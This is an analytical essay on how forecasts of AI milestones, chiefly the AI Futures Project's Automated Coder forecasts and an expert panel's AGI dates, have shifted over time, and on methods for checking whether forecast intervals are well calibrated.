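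Norway's record is also weak evidence about the rate of narrowing, because the well-calibrated estimates all come from the second review, when planners have settled most of what they will build. NTNU (2016), a presentation from the Norwegian university that studies the scheme, lists rising costs between the two reviews as a remaining challenge. According to *Norwegian state project model*, the government responded in 2017 by setting a P50 budget target at the first review, requiring planners to log their changes and sending large increases back to the Cabinet. The good calibration thus applies to estimates made after much of the early cost growth has happened. To learn whether uncertainty falls at the right rate, researchers would need to compare the intervals from both reviews with the final costs of the same projects.

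Project teams without outside reviewers can still base the width of their ranges on past errors. Jørgensen and Sjøberg propose this for software in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution* and demonstrate it on 145 projects. To learn how fast the ranges should narrow, a company would also have to record the estimated time left at several stages of each project and later divide the actual time left by each estimate. If eight in ten projects estimated to have two months left had needed between two and seven months, the next manager who expects to finish in two months should give that range. She should also move her best guess later, because the whole range is at or above her estimate.

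## AI milestone forecasts: how their medians and intervals have changed

People who forecast when AI systems will reach some level of ability can't count the unfinished tasks, as the manager of a late project can, because nobody knows how much work remains. To see whether their intervals change at the right rate, we need the same people to forecast the same milestone several times and give a range as well as a median each time, but few do.

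The most detailed public record comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland have published forecasts of the same milestone since December 2025. Brendan Halstead joined them in August 2026.

### Forecasts of the Automated Coder

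The milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts below come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). A dash means the group showed the distribution only as a chart.

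| Forecast made | Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | – | Late 2029 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 | 57 years |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | – | Mid-2028 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Lifland | – | Mid-2030 | – | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
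| August 2026 | Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |
| August 2026 | Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |

(The April update gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, not the middle of the year.)

Lifland's interval became about 14 years narrower between December and August, while his median moved about two and a half years earlier. Nearly all the narrowing came from the late end moving earlier, since his 10th percentile stayed in mid-2027. But his uncertainty about the remaining time grew in relative terms. In December, his interval ran from 1.5 to 59 years, so the upper end was about 40 times the lower. In August, it ran from ten months to 44 years, a ratio of more than 50.

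Some of the narrowing may come from a change in the question. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not been clear about whether they were allowing for government action to slow it down, though some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Excluding deliberate slowdowns removes some of the latest dates, so an interval could shrink even if the forecasters had learned nothing new about AI.

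The late end of Kokotajlo's interval must also have moved much earlier. In December his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, but by August he gave only a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030. He had deliberately widened his model's distribution in December, keeping the median but allowing a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050.

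Kokotajlo and Lifland had reasons to move their dates earlier. Their forecasting model relied heavily on the task time horizon, a measure of AI ability used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. New AI models kept to the faster trend that began in 2024, so in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

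Judgements of this kind can move Kokotajlo's date by more than the width of his August interval. In December, he reported that assuming steady exponential growth in the horizon, instead of growth that speeds up, would move his date five years later, to 2034. Steady growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030. The choice mattered less by August because he had other methods to rely on, but a three-year interval leaves little room for error about the shape of a trend.

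The group's older forecasts are mostly medians. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, but had moved later to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by January 2026. Reversals like these would be unremarkable with a 50-year interval but harder to defend with a three-year one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked the group to plot how its full distributions had changed, which would show whether the revisions were too large for the stated uncertainty.

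### Why the forecasters became more confident

In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their forecast dates had hardly changed but that they felt "somewhat more confident". They had added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Both gave dates close to those estimated from the task time horizon. Kokotajlo therefore made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's.

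The simplest version of the uplift method produces a forecast that depends heavily on a few inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

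But estimates of present uplift vary widely. METR's study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, reported an average of 4. If uplift is 4 and the other inputs stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives in the autumn of 2027. If uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, it arrives in the spring of 2030, close to his 90th percentile. Uncertainty about how useful AI was in August could therefore move the date by two and a half years, before allowing for doubt about the trend.

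Agreement between methods is a good reason to narrow an interval if the methods could have disagreed. Here it was weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because the methods differ only in how they set the level of ability that an Automated Coder needs. They share the rest of the model, and the same person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

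Kokotajlo's colleagues adjusted the model in the other direction. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

Lifland's caution had proved justified before. The model behind *AI 2027* had a median of 2027 or 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, while his own median was 2030. When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, its median moved three to five years later. Most of that shift came from better modelling, including fixing a bug and an assumption the forecasters hadn't realised they were making, rather than from new evidence about AI. As with the economists' forecasts two years ahead, an interval taken directly from a model doesn't include the chance that the forecaster will replace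 the model.

### A surprise within three months

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had used their model to forecast the size of this speedup in November 2026. Even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more below 4%.

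The forecasters were unsure about the present as well as the future, so their error could be large even though they were forecasting a quantity at a fixed date a short time ahead. The pace they were forecasting depended on what was happening inside AI companies, which they couldn't observe directly. In August their model used 15 points a year as the current growth rate of an index of AI ability. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on the company's own version of such an index since October 2025. The indexes differ and METR's estimate includes internal models, but much of the surprise seems to have come from faster growth that had begun long before the forecast.

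The outcome of 1.7 is itself an estimate. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI's share of the extra 0.9 is therefore about 0.72, which gives 1.7. If the total were 1.5, the same calculation would give 1.4, which might have been well inside Kokotajlo's distribution. The public version of the report also omits the evidence for METR's view that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

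Even if 1.7 is right, it is a single miss. If Kokotajlo's distribution was bell-shaped, an outcome this high had a 4% chance if the centre and width were right, 19% if the distribution should have been twice as wide, and 23% if the width was right but the centre was one standard deviation too low. The outcome was therefore about five times as likely with either fault as with neither, but it barely helps to show which fault is more likely. Five is probably too high, since the group forecasts many quantities and wrote about this one because it was surprising.

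The group has listed some possible explanations but has not settled on one. The agreement between methods in August seems to have given less protection against error than Kokotajlo had hoped, because a wrong estimate of the current rate of progress could affect all the methods at once.

The miss doesn't show that anyone's interval for the Automated Coder was wrong, because that milestone has no known date yet and faster progress is compatible with all three August intervals. The November post forecasts a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and gives no new intervals for the Automated Coder. The new milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors all think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had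 expected the fastest progress of them, with a 50% chance before 2029.

However, an AI system that can replace all human researchers must also be able to do their coding, so anyone who thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 should think the same of the Automated Coder. That implies a median for Lifland at least two years earlier than the January 2030 he gave in August. His 10th percentile was June 2027, so his old interval included such dates, but he had considered them fairly unlikely.

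### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when most panellists agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also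 gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The condition makes the forecast look earlier and narrower than it is. Multiplying by the 80% chance gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is therefore in the late 2050s, and an 80% interval has no upper end this century, because there is a 20% chance that the event won't happen by 2100. (This is approximate, since the median answers to different questions need not come from the same expert.)

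The panel has not yet published a second forecast of this date on the same terms, so we can't tell from the results whether its interval is narrowing. But the survey also asked for the longest 80% task time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

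A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the average since 2019. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had adopted in April, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours. The experts seem to have expected the slower trend to return, and growth to slow further after 2026. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies only a little over one doubling in the three or four years after the end of 2026.

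As of 6 October, METR had last updated its time-horizon page on 8 May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On 20 November, METR published a broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the assessment includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the original plot, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. A horizon from the new tasks is not quite what the panel was forecasting in April, so anyone scoring the forecasts will have to decide which tasks count.

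The measurement is also uncertain. METR fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Forecasters of time horizons can't reasonably make their intervals narrower than the measurement error, even on the last day of the year.

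### Were the errors of centre or of width?

Scored forecasts of AI progress have mostly turned out too low in recent years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. On the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists three tests on which they did so: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

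The same thing happened to the expert panel in late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A five-year forecast should not usually come true that quickly, though luck may have helped because the score came from a small set of problems.

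In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, with a computer-checked proof.

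Most of these comparisons use medians, so they show that the medians were too low but not whether the intervals were too narrow. A forecaster with a median of 2054 and a 10th percentile of 2026 would have been surprised but not badly calibrated. Todd himself gave such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027, and events with a 7% chance sometimes happen.

Todd also gave intervals for five of his own forecasts. He counts three as successes and two as misses, though two of the successes were forecasts for the end of 2026 and were not yet final when he wrote. In both misses, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had already scored 94% by September. His interval for the 80% task time horizon, about five to nine hours, did much better than the expert panel's median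 of 3.4 hours.

Even if all five questions had resolved, three hits would be weak evidence about coverage. With perfectly calibrated 80% intervals on independent questions, Todd would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. The questions also weren't independent, because faster AI progress raises test scores, revenue and task time horizons together.

Errors in a forecast's centre are hard to separate from errors in its width. Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or the older one would return, and often put his forecast halfway between them. That is a reasonable centre for someone who finds the two equally likely, but the interval has to reach both trends. If the faster one continues, all of his outcomes will be above the centre. An observer might conclude that his forecasts were biased, when the mistake was that his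 intervals were too narrow to cover a trend he had considered possible. To tell the difference, we would need forecasts from several periods, some with faster progress than expected and some with slower.

There is some evidence from slower periods. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. The scenario described the course they thought most likely, and their medians were later, so this doesn't directly test their intervals. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also mentions overshooting in that year's forecasts, but argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of it.

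The clearest sign that intervals were too narrow comes from an older set of AI questions on Metaculus. Of the 16 resolved numeric questions that bore on the speed or safety of AI, eight turned out in the direction of faster or less safe progress than the community's median and eight in the other direction, so the medians were not obviously biased. But only two outcomes fell inside the 50% intervals, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated intervals would do that badly only about once in 500 times. The two outcomes that fell inside were for the two questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which is easier to extrapolate than progress on a new test.

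A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests that an interval can also be too narrow when the forecast looks only a year ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her 14 January forecast of the longest 50% task time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she expected AI to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure a horizon that long.

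Time horizons grow by doubling, so doublings are a sensible unit for measuring the change. Cotra's 80th percentile was about 0.7 doublings above her median, which implies a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings. Her new best guess was at least two doublings higher, or more than two standard deviations. If her January interval had been right, she would have had only about a 1% chance of needing to raise her best guess that much at any time in the year, let alone within two months. The model's measured horizon hardly justified such certainty, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra also relied on how many long tasks the model could complete and on examples of AI agents finishing software projects that would take people weeks. As with the November miss, she wrote about the forecast because it had gone wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such intervals fail.

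### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

The range of opinion among forecasters can be much smaller or larger than the uncertainty of the forecast, though people often treat the two as the same. In August the three medians for the Automated Coder at the AI Futures Project ran from November 2027 to January 2030, a range of 26 months. A journalist who reported that experts expected it "between 2027 and 2030" would have stated less uncertainty than any of the three forecasters did, including Kokotajlo.

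The expert panel's results include both kinds of range, those showing a forecaster's own uncertainty and those showing disagreement between forecasters. The median expert gave a 25% chance that AI companies' value per employee would be $13 million or less in 2026, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. This range shows a typical expert's uncertainty. A quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. These figures show disagreement between forecasters, but not how sure each superforecaster was.

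Forecasters can disagree less while each remains just as uncertain. If they read the same METR report and move towards the same date, their medians will converge, but they may have learned little about how wrong that date could be. In November all the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but the probabilities they gave for AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so none was close to certain.

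Some disagreements come from judgements that are hard to check. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed much of the difference between his dates and Kokotajlo's to intuition about where progress in coding agents was heading. They also disagreed about how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions, which matters more for what happens after the Automated Coder arrives. Forecasters may also disagree about what test scores mean, and accurate forecasts of the scores would not settle that. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores for 2025, but points out that someone who thinks tests are a poor guide to real ability could expect high scores and still give a late date.

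Individual panelists also seem to change their answers more than their stated uncertainty would justify. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point, and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

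If 26% of people move by more than a point, the average squared revision is at least 0.26. The experts' average distribution in 2026 had a variance of at least about 1. If their uncertainty was similar in 2025 and news arrived at a steady pace until 2040, nine months would justify an average squared revision of only about 0.05. Many people more likely gave a somewhat different answer because they were thinking about a vague question afresh than because AI news was unusually informative in those months. Such news would be expected to push most of the large revisions in the same direction. Small changes in a forecaster's interval from one survey to the next may therefore mean very little.

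When forecasters give full distributions, however, events can eventually settle their disagreements. Kokotajlo's August forecast gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder will not have arrived by April 2030, and Lifland's gives nearly 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, and development hasn't been deliberately slowed, the odds should shift towards Lifland's forecast by a factor of almost five. If it has arrived, they should shift towards Kokotajlo's by a factor of less than two.

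## How to track an AI milestone forecast over time

Forecasters can learn something about the quality of their intervals before 2030, but only if they record each forecast in a form they can compare with the next.

### What to record

At each update, a forecaster should write down the date, the exact definition of the milestone, at least three percentiles, the chance that the milestone never happens, and the conditions the forecast assumes. If she uses a model, she should keep its output separate from her own adjusted forecast.

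The definition is the easiest of these to lose track of. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone twice, from the Superhuman Coder to the less demanding Automated Coder and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher. A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. In the group's earlier work, a Superhuman AI Researcher had to match a company's best researchers working 30 times as fast and in 30 times the numbers. In the group's December 2025 model, it only has to match the best researchers.

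Cotra's milestone changed too. In January 2026 she forecast when an AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by no more than 25%. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she was using "parity", the point at which the company would be better off losing those staff than losing its AI agents. She expects the two milestones to arrive at about the same time and thinks her forecasts aren't precise enough for the difference to matter. A forecaster who is less sure that two definitions are interchangeable can forecast both on the same day, so that any gap between the forecasts comes from the wording alone.

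Three percentiles are enough to show how lopsided an interval is. Kokotajlo's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for the Automated Coder were 5, 15 and 44 months after mid-August 2026, each about three times as far away as the one before. Lifland's were 10, 41 and 530 months away, so his median was about four times as far away as his 10th percentile, but his 90th was about 13 times as far away as his median. The 75th and 95th percentiles are also worth recording, because they become the new median and 90th percentile if the median date passes without the event.

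The chance that the milestone never happens needs its own entry because, as in the search for the wreck, an interval can look ordinary until that chance is large enough to leave it with no upper end.

Conditions can make a forecast impossible to score. The August forecasts assume that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI development. If they do, nobody will be able to say whether the forecasts were right. In November, Lifland and colleagues themselves called for a pause or a slower pace, so this could well happen. A forecaster can guard against an unscorable forecast by also giving the chance that the condition holds, or a second forecast without the condition.

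### Separating time, news and changes of model

An interval can change width because time has passed without the event, the forecaster has received news, or she has changed her model or definition. To separate these causes, she can update the old forecast in steps. First, she removes the dates that have passed from the old distribution and rescales the rest. Next, she puts the new data into the old model without changing its assumptions. Last, she changes the model or definition. The causes can interact, so she should use the same order every time.

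Without these steps, changes in opposite directions can cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose a forecaster's interval is 40 months wide. Over the next year, the passage of time widens it to 44 months, news narrows it to 24, and a stricter definition widens it back to 40. Anyone who saw only the published intervals would think she had learned nothing.

### How much time alone widens an interval

Kokotajlo's August forecast shows how to calculate the effect of time. His three percentiles (5, 15 and 44 months) fit a lognormal distribution well, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The natural logarithm of 15/5 is 1.10 and that of 44/15 is 1.08. Each end of a bell curve's 80% interval is 1.28 standard deviations from the median, so dividing by 1.28 gives a standard deviation of the logarithm, usually called sigma, of about 0.86 or 0.84. With a median of 15 months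 and a sigma of 0.85, the 80% interval runs from 5.0 to 44.6 months, which is 39.5 months wide, compared with 39 for the published interval.

Suppose mid-November 2027 arrives without an Automated Coder and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. He had put half of his probability before that date, so he has to remove that half and double the rest. A tenth of the remaining half is 5 percentage points of the original forecast, so the old 55th percentile becomes the new 10th. The old 75th becomes the new median, and the old 95th becomes the new 90th.

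In the fitted distribution, the old 55th, 75th and 95th percentiles are 16.7, 26.6 and 60.7 months after August 2026. Fifteen months have passed, so the remaining time has a median of 11.6 months and an 80% interval of 1.7 to 45.7 months. The interval has widened from about 39 months to 44, and its upper end has moved from the spring of 2030 to September 2031. The table repeats the calculation for other dates. (The widths come from unrounded figures.)

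| Date, if there is still no Automated Coder | 10th percentile of months left | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 44.6 | 39.5 |
| January 2027 | 2.1 | 11.7 | 41.8 | 39.8 |
| June 2027 | 1.7 | 11.2 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| November 2027 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| February 2029 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 54.9 | 52.9 |

The interval hardly changes in the first few months because the hazard rate is still rising. The hazard rate peaks at about 6% a month in the autumn of 2027 and falls slowly after that, so the interval then widens faster. If we also count the 50% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by November 2027, the expected width at that date is only 22 months.

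The result depends heavily on the assumed shape, because the new upper end is the old 95th percentile, which can't be determined from the three published figures. If Kokotajlo's 95th percentile had been January 2040 instead of September 2031, the interval would have been 12 years wide with the same three figures. The lognormal also wouldn't fit Lifland's forecast, whose late tail is much longer.

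These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. They are out of date as a forecast because the November update forecasts even the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027.

### Telling news from a change of model

The November update also contains a good example of updating an old model with new evidence. Lifland and colleagues kept their August model, including its uncertainty about the inputs, and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress. In the remaining futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because that figure implies slower growth than is typical of futures chosen on the November estimate alone. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty about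 the inputs.

This method is weaker when the model assigned a low probability to what happened, because few of its simulated futures remain after filtering. The August model gave a speedup this large very little chance, so the filtered forecast relies on unusual futures from a model that may be wrong. A forecaster in that position has good reason to change the model as well, but should publish the filtered result first.

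Changing the model can move a forecast date even when there is no news. In the simple uplift method, Kokotajlo assumed that an Automated Coder would make engineers 20 times as fast, while the full model implies 32 times in its median case. If the gain doubles every five months, the higher figure adds three and a half months. In August, the AI Futures Project also dropped an approximation that treated current AI progress as if AI contributed nothing to it. That approximation had made the model's dates too early, so the correction moves them later.

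Some revisions are hard to classify as either a response to data or a change of model. Kokotajlo was responding to data when he shortened his estimate of the doubling time of the task time horizon in April. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, which changed an assumption of the model, but he did so because a new AI system had impressed him. It seems best to count such a revision as a change of model and note what prompted it, since another forecaster could have seen the same system and left the assumption alone.

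### Whether a year of data should narrow the interval

A reader of the December 2025 model post asked whether data from 2026 should be expected to reduce uncertainty about the time to an Automated Coder, and by how much. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty should fall on average "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily rise. If the expected date moved earlier or stayed about the same, the forecasters would probably be slightly more confident. If it moved later, they might be less confident because the probability would be spread over more years. Computing power and the number of researchers also grow more slowly further into the future, so the same progress would take longer.

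The lognormal example shows how large the first effect can be. With a sigma of 0.85, the 80% interval is always 2.6 times as wide as the median time left. News that moves the median six months later therefore widens the interval by about 16 months, even if the forecaster's relative uncertainty has not changed.

The reply is right about the average if uncertainty means variance and the average includes futures in which the Automated Coder arrives during the year. Those futures had little weight in the average in December 2025 because Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, so nearly all of the expected narrowing had to come from news. By August, Lifland's median had moved earlier and his interval had narrowed, which is the pattern the reply described, though the new condition probably accounts for some of the narrowing.

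A forecaster can use the law of total variance to work out how much her uncertainty should fall, based on how far she expects to revise her best guess. Measuring the logarithm of the time from a fixed date, such as August 2026, keeps a few very late dates from dominating the variance. Suppose her forecast has a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.85 on this scale, which is a variance of 0.72, and she expects a year of data to raise or lower her best guess by a factor of about 1.35. The logarithm of 1.35 is 0.30, so revisions account for 0.30 squared, or 0.09, of the variance. That leaves 0.63, so her sigma should fall only slightly, to 0.80. She should expect it to halve within a year only if she expects to double or halve her best guess.

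### Scoring indicators with known dates

Nobody can score a forecast of the Automated Coder until it arrives or enough deadlines pass. In the meantime, a forecaster can give intervals for related quantities that resolve on known dates, then compare her errors with her stated uncertainty, as economists do. For example, Kokotajlo's August medians imply that AI should make engineers 3.3 times as fast in February 2027 and 6.3 times as fast in August 2027. If he added an interval to each figure and made new forecasts every quarter, he could eventually calculate error ratios at lead times of three, six and 12 months. He would also have to name the survey or experiment that will settle each question, because current estimates of the speedup range from almost nothing to fourfold.

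Kokotajlo had already suggested this kind of check in the AI Futures Project's comment thread on the December model. He wrote that he was eager for real data on how much AI was speeding up research, so that he could compare them with the model and adjust its inputs. METR supplied an estimate less than a year later, and it contradicted the model. Another commenter in the thread asked for smaller, testable milestones, with a record of when each named forecaster expected them.

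Cotra's forecasts for 2026 come close to this. In January she named two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. When she scored them in August, AI had clearly managed two of the five easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel, but had not clearly managed any of the harder tasks. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

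Ten questions are too few to test her calibration, because almost any likely result is compatible with good forecasting. If her probabilities were exactly right and the questions independent, there would be a 33% chance that AI completes all five easier tasks by the end of the year, and a 26% chance that it completes three or fewer.

Several answers were also matters of opinion. Cotra asked two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the scoring, and they disagreed about whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party. Her hardest mathematics task was to write a paper that a top journal could publish. By August, AI systems had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people told her that AI couldn't yet explain the work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and felt AI had met the test in spirit. A forecaster who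 wants usable scores should let somebody else decide such cases, or at least write down in advance which part of the task matters.

Tracking more indicators adds limited information, because faster AI progress moves most of them together. If the errors on any two indicators have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 indicators provide about as much information about a forecaster's average error as two independent ones would. The result also depends on how the indicators are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was 58–66% as fast as in *AI 2027* when they averaged by category. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They trust the lower figures more. Under the group's formula for converting pace into a date, the Automated Coder arrives in April 2028 at 58% and in about May 2027 at 84%, so the choice of average alone shifts the date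 by 11 months.

Another problem with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, is that scores stop rising once AI gets everything right. Several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, so the next one can't measure their improvement. Forecasts for a nearly solved test also look accurate simply because the score can't be far from 100%. Revenue has no such ceiling, but the AI Futures Project points out that it also depends on companies' profit margins and how much computing power they devote to customers.

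Even a good record on indicators may be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the milestone. Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones. Readers can more easily judge how indicators bear on the milestone if the forecaster says beforehand how much each possible result would move her milestone date.

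### Testing whether revisions are predictable

A consistent forecaster expects her probability to stay the same on average. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to fears of an AI catastrophe. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a better model came out, though they could have predicted that models would improve. He concludes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability of something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. For example, someone at 1% who saw a 60% chance of later being at 2% would expect their future probability to average at least 1.2%, which is more than their current 1%.

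The direction of a revision can still be predictable. Carlsmith says that people who think a catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to become less worried, and that growing steadily more worried is a warning sign, but he allows for exceptions. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2040, a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, and no risk otherwise. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 8%. If AGI arrives, she should expect that probability to rise to 10% before she finds out whether the AGI is safe, but it can't predictably rise much further.

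Date forecasts have a predictable direction too, because every month without the event makes an early date less likely. A test therefore has to remove the effect of time. Under the lognormal fitted to Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 was 77% in August 2026. If it hasn't arrived by mid-November 2027 and nothing else has changed, the chance should be 55%. If he says 65% at that point, news and changes of model have added 10 percentage points. For a consistent forecaster, these differences average zero across the cases where the event is still pending, and earlier ones don't help to predict later ones. (This holds for probabilities. Medians can drift when a distribution is lopsided.)

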